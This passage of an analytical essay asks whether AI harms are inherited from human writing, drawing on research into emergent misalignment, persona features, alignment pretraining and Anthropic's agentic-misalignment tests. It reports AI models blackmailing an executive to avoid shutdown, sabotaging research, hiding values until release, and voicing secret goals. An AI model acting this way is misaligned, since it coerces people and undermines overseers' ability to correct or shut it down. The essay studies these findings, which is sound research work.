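The orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it gives no reason to treat all possible goals as equally likely. If they were equally likely, the chance of an AI having goals close to human ones would be tiny. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet nearly all the strings in a library are meaningful because people wrote the books. Training on human writing might likewise make an AI's goals likely to be close to human ones.

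A May 2025 article in AI Frontiers defends something like this second picture. It argues that if a system becomes intelligent mainly by imitating people, its goals should roughly match theirs, and that language models do seem to have vaguely human goals in conversation. It also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found gaps in the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. He accepts that the thesis contains some truth but not that it makes catastrophe the default outcome.

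According to the article, this reassurance has a limit, because post-training that relies on automatic tests could pull a model's goals away from human ones. Such training resembles that of AlphaZero, a board-game program known for strategies that people found strange. Imitation and optimisation both shape a model trained this way, so it is not well described as either a random draw or a copy of a human being.

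### The evolution analogy

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies cannot choose an AI's goals by training it. They support this with an analogy to evolution, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes. By this analogy, selecting for friendly responses might not produce friendly AIs.

Natural selection favours traits that help creatures pass on their genes. A liking for sweet food helped our ancestors do this because sweet food was nourishing. Modern people have the same liking, but they have invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. They also use contraception. From their own point of view, nothing has gone wrong, because passing on genes was never their goal. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might come to want something that merely accompanied helpfulness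 during training. Once powerful enough, it would pursue that thing in forms that helped nobody.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Hanson (2025) quotes this passage in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* and objects that the argument would also apply to our human descendants. Culture and natural selection will change them too, so by that reasoning they would be joyless and would kill anyone weaker. When some people told him that AI will change faster, Hanson replied that human culture also changes quickly, and that he did not see why clock time should matter more than how much the creatures involved experience.

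The analogy also leaves open how predictable the failures are. In a comment on a repost of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argues that one could have predicted a taste for ice cream, because any creature with limited brainpower will detect good food by a few simple features and so will also respond to new things that have them. Erich Grunewald answers that nobody could have predicted poetry or monasteries this way. They could both be right. A developer might know that training will probably go wrong somewhere without knowing where, and that knowledge would be of little practical use.

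Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticised the analogy itself before the book came out, in his essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes the essay in its list of critiques.

Pope objects that evolution and AI training act on different things. Evolution selects genes, which set up how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each brain then adjusts its own connections as it learns from its own life. AI training adjusts a model's internal numbers directly, so it is more like learning during a lifetime. A woman who loves ice cream has eaten and enjoyed it, so her own learning rewarded exactly the taste she now has. Her mind did not learn one goal and then switch to another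 in new surroundings.

Pope also explains humanity's sudden rise differently. For most of history, nearly everything a person learned died with them, until culture let each generation build on the last. AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

This objection makes the analogy much weaker evidence, but it doesn't remove the risk that training will go wrong. The robot hand learned to fake a grasp because the evaluators' choices had rewarded fake grasps, as one would expect from Pope's account. Developers still have to worry about accidentally rewarding the wrong thing and about situations that never came up in training.

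Another comment on Hanson's essay quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks dogs are a better comparison for AI than wild animals. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have mostly selected for friendliness. Companies likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they hurry to fix a chatbot that behaves badly.

Selecting for friendliness works with dogs partly because an aggressive dog does not wait until it has a new owner to show its aggression. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024), the philosophers Michael Dale and Bradford Saad explain why an AI system might hide its values until after its release. If the system's values changed during training and it knew that revealing the change would prevent its release, it would have a reason to go on behaving as before. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child in a strict religious home who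 has doubts but does not pursue them until she has left. If an AI system did this, companies would be using misleading evidence to choose which systems to release.

### A mirror of human dealings

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, accept that AI systems get their behaviour from people, and find this alarming. They are responding to reports that language models resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces. They say the models were reproducing something common in human affairs, although some people saw the blackmail as a sign of an alien will. A model learns from contracts, treaties, negotiations and quarrels, and in many of these the stronger party forces the weaker one to accept its terms.

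Their account uses the anthropologist Alan Fiske's four basic kinds of relationship:

- **Communal sharing:** members of a group treat one another as equivalent, as when a family shares its food.
- **Authority ranking:** subordinates obey, and superiors take responsibility for them.
- **Equality matching:** people take turns or return favours in kind.
- **Market pricing:** people deal with one another through prices, wages and other ratios.

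On this account, blackmail combines authority with a market, because the blackmailer can impose his terms and is selling his silence. Sornette and colleagues say it differs only in degree from ultimatums, debt traps and treaties that strong states force on weak ones.

Models are usually cooperative because most writing is cooperative and because human raters reward politeness. But Sornette and colleagues think that feedback from raters only changes how readily a model shows each pattern of behavior it learned from that writing, and doesn't remove any of them. If a model has damaging information about someone and faces being shut down, it becomes more likely to show the coercive patterns.

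A model could plausibly learn to blackmail someone from human writing, without having any alien goals. But any recognisably human behaviour would seem to confirm this explanation, since cooperation can be attributed to cooperative writing and coercion to coercive writing. A model might also arrive at threats through reasoning about what would succeed, much as AlphaGo Zero, without learning from human games, found sequences that human Go players use. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing a model's training text and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

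Sornette and colleagues also allow for an exception to their view, warning that forbidding a model to use strategies that work well in human affairs could create conflicts inside it and lead to new, unintended behaviour. If so, some harmful behaviour would come from the conflict between human examples and human prohibitions, and might resemble neither.

Sornette and colleagues are mainly concerned about amplification. Societies have always had conflicting values and bad policies, but they survived because people were slow, news travelled slowly and most failures stayed local. The researchers call these obstacles "frictions" and expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, to remove many of them. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when an automated system wrongly warned of a nuclear attack. The officer on duty,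 Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the warning and reported it as false. A faster system with nobody in his position might have had no such check.

This point about frictions counts against premise (3). Societies have known about blackmail for centuries, but that knowledge is only part of what limits it. A human blackmailer has to find a secret, can handle only so many victims, and risks arrest with each one. If an AI system could search millions of private messages and write to thousands of people at once, it could overwhelm a police force that copes with the occasional blackmailer. So Sornette and colleagues support premises (1) and (2) but give a good reason to reject (3), and without (3) the conclusion that AI adds no new kind of danger does not follow.

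They would probably call the result amplified harm, since they deny that models introduce fundamentally new forms of misbehaviour. But if the old safeguards fail, the harm also counts as new under the safeguards test, even though the injury and the method are old. They propose deliberately keeping some frictions, such as compulsory delays and several stages of approval for decisions that would be hard to reverse. If that worked, premise (3) might become true again for these harms, though only because people had built new safeguards.

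Sornette and colleagues also think that giving everyone the same powerful tools may make people more equal in simple contests with fixed rules. In complicated economies, however, new tools keep creating new opportunities, and they expect a few people or firms to find most of them first.

### From "inherited" to "no worse"

Even if AI systems take their values from people, they could still be worse than people.

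A model can understand values without holding them, just as a good swindler knows what his victim loves and fears without sharing those feelings. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what both kind people and swindlers write. Success at this shows that the model understands both, but not which of their values, if any, will guide its actions. According to the persona selection model, post-training selects one of the many characters a language model has learned to simulate. That would bring the language model closer to holding values, provided that post-training selected the right character.

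Hanson would say that children also begin by acting as if they had their parents' values. In the conversation Lantz paraphrases, Grace suggests that people may be different because they are a particular kind of biological creature, while an AI could have any values. Hanson replies that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. But every culture anthropologists have studied consisted of people with human bodies and childhoods, so their variety is weak evidence about the values of beings without either.

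Dale and Saad set this issue aside and ask only which values an AI should act on. That is enough for many purposes. A patient does not need to know whether a medical AI cares about her if it always does what a caring doctor would do. But whether it cares matters in situations nobody tested for, because a system that only imitates care might not act as a caring doctor would.

It is also unclear whose values the system would inherit. People disagree, and Sornette and colleagues point to a result in economics, Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. A simple example shows the difficulty. Three people rank three policies:

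- Ann prefers A to B and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C and C to A.
- Cara prefers C to A and A to B.

Of Ann, Ben and Cara, two prefer policy A to policy B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the AI chooses, two of them would prefer the same alternative. An AI system could still take on Ann's values, or its developer's, but the fact that those values are human might not reassure Ben and Cara much.

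Human values have also permitted atrocities. Sornette and colleagues list infanticide, honour killings and caste systems among practices that some societies have defended as moral. An AI system that faithfully learned human values from a respectable slaveholder would learn to accept slavery. Dale and Saad write that, given humanity's record, aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

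### Errors that evolution left behind

Some of our mistakes may be harder to see than the slaveholder's. Dale and Saad examine *evolutionary debunking arguments*, according to which natural selection shaped some or all of our moral values but does not track moral truth. In their example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If we favour our own group because this helped our ancestors survive, perhaps we should be similarly suspicious of that preference.

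Some philosophers apply this argument to all of morality, which Dale and Saad consider its least plausible form. Others apply it only to particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. All versions are controversial, partly because they may cast doubt on too many other beliefs. But Dale and Saad point out that even an uncertain argument can affect how confident we should be in our values, and therefore in the values we give to machines.

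If our values are badly wrong, Dale and Saad expect that an AI aligned with those values would do enormous moral damage, but they see no clear reason to think it would do more than we already do by living by them. This is close to the claim that inherited harm is no worse than the harm people already do, but it leaves out how much the system can do with the values it inherits. Suppose that people are wrong to care so little about farm animals. An AI system that shared their attitude and made intensive farming much cheaper could cause more suffering than its makers ever did, even though its values were the same as theirs.

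Teaching an AI to correct our mistakes is dangerous because it could end up with aims that no human has, even if it learned everything from people. Dale and Saad imagine a system that learns, for good reasons, to stop favouring humans over animals because this preference came from tribal instincts. It might then notice that our special concern for friends and family has a similar origin, and drop that too. The system would have used human books and human arguments to reach a value that hardly any human holds.

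Imitation does not obviously solve this problem. If the people that a system imitates handle these arguments badly, so will the system. Developers would need many examples of people handling them well, but experts disagree about how to do that. Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because a wrong response to such an argument could make a safe system dangerous, but a correct response would not make a dangerous system safe.

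One proposal is to give power to a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. A proposed test uses three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model: a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters would give them made-up evidence that our belief that early death is bad is merely a product of evolution. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person did not exist. A single vote against would prevent the killing. The test depends on the three not sharing the same mistake, and copies of one model might well share some.

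### Human values with unusual power

Even ordinary human values might be dangerous in a system without ordinary human limits. AI Frontiers points out that humans themselves pose a catastrophic risk to humanity. They compete for scarce resources, which can lead even reasonable people into crime and war. AI Frontiers expects humans and AIs to compete too, and proposes giving sufficiently capable AIs rights to own property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, so that both sides have more to gain from cooperation.

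This proposal relies on the incentives that normally deter crime. These incentives work on most people because most people cannot take what they want by force and get away with it. Dale and Saad make the related point that a personal assistant that can significantly affect only its owner may reasonably follow the owner's preferences, but no one person's preferences should govern a system that could shape the whole future of humanity. Values that would be harmless in the assistant could be disastrous in the more powerful system.

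Wiener saw a version of this problem in slavery. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and completely obedient, and Wiener thought these wishes conflict. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their less intelligent Roman masters. But Romans outnumbered any one Greek slave, while an AI system that can run many copies of itself might not be outnumbered.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that AIs would not necessarily take each other's side. Intelligent people could perhaps overpower everyone else if they all worked together, but they don't, because they have different interests and do not think of themselves as a group. A plotting AI would also have to tell other AIs its plans, and any of them might report it. Human conspirators face the same restraint, because they need accomplices and cannot fully trust them. The commenter thinks this applies even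 to copies of the same model. The restraint would protect people less if copies that started with the same values usually agreed about what to do.

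## Experiments that trace harmful behaviour to human text

Researchers test whether a model learned a harmful behaviour from people or developed it on its own by changing the text it learns from and checking whether its behaviour changes, or by examining its internal activity during the harmful behaviour. Their results are evidence for or against premises (1) and (2), that AI systems get their aims and habits from people and so cause harms of kinds that people already cause.

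### Prejudice learned from word statistics

The evidence is oldest, and probably strongest, for social prejudice. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a study in *Science* of a program that turned each word into a list of numbers, using only statistics about which words appear near one another on web pages. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, the researchers calculated

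s(w) = (average similarity of w to the words in A) − (average similarity of w to the words in B)

A word gets a high score if it tends to appear near pleasant words rather than unpleasant ones. Flowers scored higher than insects, and first names common among white Americans scored higher than names common among Black Americans. Psychologists find the same pattern when they time how quickly people sort such words.

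This program only fitted word statistics, and nobody rated its output, so the text is the only apparent source of its prejudice. Modern language models go through further training, which could remove such prejudice or merely hide it. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. The texts did not mention race. The models described the writers of African American English less favourably, matched them with less prestigious jobs and, in made-up trials, sentenced them to death more often. The models' answers were much more positive when the researchers asked openly about Black people. Training on human ratings had apparently changed how the models talked about race without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

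In 2025 Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found a similar prejudice against speakers of German dialects. But in their tests the prejudice was stronger when the researchers explicitly called people dialect speakers, perhaps because companies train their models to be careful about race but not about dialect speakers.

People judged one another by dialect long before computers, so dialect prejudice in language models is an inherited harm, though it may not be an exact copy. Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' hidden stereotypes about African Americans were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in experiments with people. The models might exaggerate the prejudice in their training text, or people might write things that they would not admit to a psychologist.

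### One model, many characters

Blackmail requires something more like a character, who wants something and plans how to get it, whereas a prejudice can be a simple association between words. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* how a language model might acquire such a character. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

To predict what happens next in a story about two colleagues who secretly want the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. By predicting a huge amount of text, it learns to simulate many personas, or characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. According to the persona selection model, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this character. Marks and colleagues compare the language model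 to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story.

They treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. In its simplest form, the rule is

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would give this answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful assistant starts with a weight of 99 and a malicious one with a weight of 1, and that the malicious one is ten times as likely to slip a security hole into a program. After one example of such a program, the weights are 99 and 10, and after two they are 99 and 100, so the malicious assistant is slightly ahead. Marks and colleagues doubt that real training is quite this simple, because post-training also creates some internal patterns that pre-training did not.

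Their model bears directly on premise (2). If it is right, dangerous behaviour should look familiar, because it will come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than alien drives. Developers would then have plenty of human examples to help them recognise it.

An aim can be familiar from human text even if no human has held it. In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued that its goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this. The model had probably read about the paperclip machine that writers on AI risk use as an example. The paperclip goal does not fit premise (1), that people had the aim first, because people imagined a machine with this aim but never wanted to turn everything into paperclips themselves.

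The persona selection model is also hard to test because it is unclear what would count as evidence against it. Language models sometimes behave unlike any character. One told a user that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues answer that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, much as an author who does not know the boiling point of water cannot write a competent chemist. That explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but if it is applied to all strange behaviour, no behaviour could refute the theory. The best tests are therefore experiments in which the theory and its rivals predict different results.

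### Insecure code and broad hostility

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment on models that already behaved like ordinary assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained the models further on about 6,000 programming examples in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming and said, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions. In the version *Nature* published in 2026, the researchers reported rates of up to 50%.

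Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the research that named the effect, notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on examples in which users asked for insecure code, say for a class on computer security.

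This last control is the most revealing because the code was just as insecure. The persona selection model explains the difference. A careful assistant and a malicious one would both supply insecure code to a teacher who asked for it, so training on that code leaves their weights at 99 and 1. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, and praising a child for actual bullying.

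In related experiments, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds answered other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. Another model learned to answer like the good Terminator, the robot from the second film. When the researchers told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the murderous Terminator of that film. Both results are hard to explain unless the models had learned something like a character or a period from the text they were trained on earlier.

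A rival explanation of emergent misalignment, indicated by the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow training erodes a model's safety alignment. The model would lose restraints added in post-training and need not adopt a villain's role. Its hostility would still predate the training on insecure code. But in its simplest form, this explanation does not easily explain the control results, because training on secure code or on requested insecure code should also have eroded the restraints.

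Under both explanations, the hostile answers look at least partly inherited. The jump from insecure code to hostility looks less human. Programmers often write insecure code, mostly because they are careless or in a hurry, but few of them want to enslave anyone. Picking up one bad habit at work does not make a programmer harmful in the rest of his life. So even if the hostility came from human text, the way a narrow fault spread to everything else may be new.

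### Looking for the villain inside the model

If post-training selects among characters, something inside the model should correspond to them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They found that several features associated with misaligned characters were more active after the model was trained on bad examples. They named the most influential one the "toxic persona".

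Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while a model is writing, which they call steering. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model more misaligned and weakening it made the model less misaligned. They could also reverse the misalignment by training the model on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to good behaviour. By monitoring the feature, they could sometimes detect a harmful training procedure before tests of the model's answers did.

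According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. This fits their theory that training on bad examples shifts a model towards villainous characters it has already learned to represent. But the finding shows only what the feature represents. A child who recognises cruelty in a novel may have learned about it from a neighbour, and the feature's response likewise doesn't show that the model learned the behaviour from those documents.

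In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. By steering single features, they made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched one million web documents from a pre-training collection for text connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

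The training that Vetter and colleagues studied also weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Both explanations of emergent misalignment may therefore be partly right, and a model may start to act like bad characters as its good assistant character weakens.

The steering experiments are good evidence that these features cause misbehaviour, because changing the features changed the behaviour. The search through web documents is weaker evidence about where the features came from. To show that stories about villains created them, researchers would have to train a model without such stories and find the features missing. Marks and colleagues also warn that features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that appear later. If so, researchers using these methods would overestimate how often misbehaviour has human-looking causes.

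### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous. They trained four models from scratch and varied only the training text about AI.

One model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed about 9% of the pre-training text, including most discussion of AI and most unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two models learned from the ordinary text plus many extra documents, which made up about 1% of their training. One model's extra documents showed AIs behaving badly in tempting situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. Other language models wrote these documents in formats such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

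The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to the AI's own values while appearing loyal to the developers. The bad action was always useful for many different goals. The extra documents covered situations taken from articles and podcasts but none taken from textbooks, so the textbook situations tested whether the models had learned anything general.

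The models chose the bad action at these rates, before any post-training:

| Training text | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the 51% in the third row is about what chance would produce. On the textbook situations, the added bad examples made no difference. Removing text about AI (second row) made the models choose better, and adding good examples (fourth row) helped far more, even in situations that the examples did not cover.

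Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training in conversation and safety. Afterwards, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that post-training may more easily correct a behaviour that appeared many times in a model's earlier training. The benefit of training on examples of good AI behaviour lasted better. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the examples did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

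The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were tested on multiple-choice questions rather than on carrying out tasks. Training each one took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, too long for the researchers to repeat it and measure how much the results varied by chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that leading companies now use. Still, this is the most direct evidence that what people write about AI can affect how AI behaves.

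The experiment supports premise (1) only in part. People invented HAL 9000, but he does not depict anything that people do, so a model that resists being switched off because HAL did is copying behaviour that people fear rather than harm that people do. Even the model trained on very little text about AI chose the bad action in 31% of one set of situations and 22% of the other. It could have learned some of that from writing about people who lie or cling to power, or it could have been guessing, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

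### Why Claude blackmailed an executive

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. The researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email account. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did this in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

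*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the 2025 report. The researchers wrote that models from every major provider they tested were willing to do at least some harm of this sort, which also included corporate espionage. They knew of no cases outside experiments at the time. They said the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion.

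People have offered three explanations. Sornette, Lera and Wu think the models were reproducing the coercion found throughout human affairs. A second explanation is that the models were imitating fiction about AI, in which machines facing shutdown tend to fight back. The third is that the models were pursuing a goal and worked out, without copying anyone, that a shutdown would keep them from reaching it. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on how AI systems mislead people, similarly separates imitation of training data from mistakes in how developers reward a system and from goals that go wrong in new situations.

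Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that post-training had mostly failed to prevent the blackmail, rather than accidentally encouraging it. When they ran a smaller version of post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. The researchers think that when the model was put in charge of an email account, it took the situation for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pre-training had taught it about how an AI in such a story behaves.

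Researchers tested whether the model was playing a character by changing the AI's name in a related scenario, where it had a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged the research quite often when it was called Claude, but did so considerably more often when it was given a random name. The name should not affect a system that is only calculating how best to reach its goal, so this result favours the idea that the model was playing a character.

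Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behaved well. The model misbehaved less afterwards, even though none of the stories involved blackmail. With a larger collection, which included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That may be right, but the experiments do not establish it. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but that does not show that stories about evil AI caused it. Nobody has trained a Claude model without science fiction to see whether it still blackmails people. Tice and colleagues did something similar with small models, and the results point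 towards Anthropic's explanation, but those models chose between two printed answers, which is very different from writing a threat.

Another of the company's results is some evidence against the idea that fiction about AI was the only source of the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They then achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of conversations in which a person, rather than the assistant, faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. It is a little surprising that examples about human conduct worked so well if the misbehaviour came only from stories about wicked machines. But such examples may improve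 the model's whole character, wherever its faults came from.

All three explanations can also be true at the same time. A model could learn how blackmail works from text about human affairs, learn from fiction to predict that an AI facing shutdown will resist, and act to protect a goal in its instructions. Blackmail would then be a familiar kind of harm, but it would be misleading to say the model had simply picked up a human habit.

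### The chimpanzee objection

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, think that researchers have read too much into experiments of this kind. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could learn sign language, systematically reviewed his recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see.

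Summerfield and colleagues say that the blackmail scenario similarly prompted its own result, because its designers put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. The experiment therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but provides little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise many such studies for lacking proper controls. Suppose researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and also gave it information that another was better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the two desserts, but it makes the news when a model wavers between finishing its task and shutting down.

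They add that language models are built to play roles. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly, even when improvising, has not shown that he would hurt anyone offstage.

If this criticism is right, the researchers would have supplied the harmful aim themselves through the conditions of use, and the model would have been following instructions that looked like a neutral description of an office. Summerfield and colleagues also say that pre-training text contains plenty of human schemes for deceiving people and gaining power, and they think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and adapt them.

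Some of Anthropic's results are hard to explain as mere obedience. In the name test, the rate of sabotage changed even though the temptation and the goal stayed the same. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original tests, so the scenario does not force every model into it. A model's training clearly affects how it responds to the scenario.

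The argument about role-play is harder to settle. In Anthropic's 2025 report, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive about 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it thought this was a test. A model that was knowingly playing a part should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. But a character in a story usually believes the story is real, so a model playing one might also write that the situation was real.

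The complaint about frequency is valid, because a 96% blackmail rate in a scenario built to tempt a model does not estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Nor does a rate of zero show that later models are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did. Anthropic admits that its tests cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to do something catastrophic on its own.

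### Whether characters explain everything

Even if the Assistant is a character drawn from human writing, it might not be responsible for everything the system does, a question Marks and colleagues leave open. On one extreme view, the language model is like a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, which has purposes of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the model is like a computer's operating system. It runs the characters but has no aims of its own, so any aim must belong to one of them.

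One of their experiments fits neither extreme well. They wrote a message in which a user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability problem of a kind the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model complete the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variations of this test, the version of the model without post-training usually had no preference between the two results.

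The Assistant was not speaking in these tests, yet its preferences affected what the user said. The language model may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to the other characters. Marks and colleagues do not think the result shows which explanation is correct.

They also describe how a system could pursue an aim that none of its characters has. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible. The language model might learn several friendly characters and a simple rule for switching to another whenever the user seems bored. Each character could be sincere and have no wish to keep anyone online, but the switching might still keep a lonely man typing until three in the morning. Someone who examined the characters one at a time would find nothing wrong.

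Marks and colleagues acknowledge that training can create goal-directed behaviour without drawing on human characters, since programs have learned to play chess and Go very well without copying human games. They think language models usually reuse such characters because that is an easy way to do well in post-training, which mostly rewards behaviour expected of a helpful person. They did not notice their theory becoming a worse guide to models' behaviour in 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training. But they think it could become much less useful as such training continues to grow, particularly if companies train AI systems for work unlike anything people do.

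## Experiments in which training adds harms that people did not supply

Training can enlarge a bias that people supplied to an AI system, and it can also reward behaviour that nobody showed the system. Human text therefore does not explain every fault in AI systems.

### How accurate prediction enlarges a bias

Suppose a bank's managers turned down 60% of past loan applicants from a poor district, and a program has to predict their decisions knowing only where each applicant lives. If it predicts a refusal with probability q, the chance that any one prediction is wrong is

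0.4q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.2q

Suppose managers refused 60% of applicants from a district, and a program trained to predict their decisions cannot distinguish between those applicants. If the program copied the managers' proportions by predicting refusal at random 60% of the time, it would be wrong 48% of the time. If it always predicted refusal, it would be wrong 40% of the time, the lowest possible rate. A program trained for accuracy therefore learns to refuse everyone in the district, including the 40% whom the managers would have accepted.

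Real programs usually have more information about each case, and the more useful that information is, the less they gain by exaggerating. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found exaggeration in a program that judged pictures of faces. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.33% of new groups as "more sad".

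They then trained the program on other sets of answers to find out why. When the answers were correct except for a few switched ones, so that 53% said "more sad", the program leaned towards sadness by the same three percentage points. When the answers were random but 53% of them said "more sad", the faces didn't help the program predict the answers, so it answered "more sad" every time, just as the bank's program refuses everyone. The real answers fell between these two cases, since people had judged only 63% of the groups correctly.

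### Passing the bias back to people

Glickman and Sharot next asked new people to do the task with the program as a partner. Each person gave an answer, saw the program's answer, and could then change their own. In a comparison chain, people took the program's place. They studied the first group's answers, judged new faces, and passed their judgements on to others. The table shows how often each group answered "more sad".

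| Stage | Chain with AI | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| AI or people who learned from the first group | 65.33% | 54.8% |
| New people, before meeting their partner | 49.9% | 50.6% |
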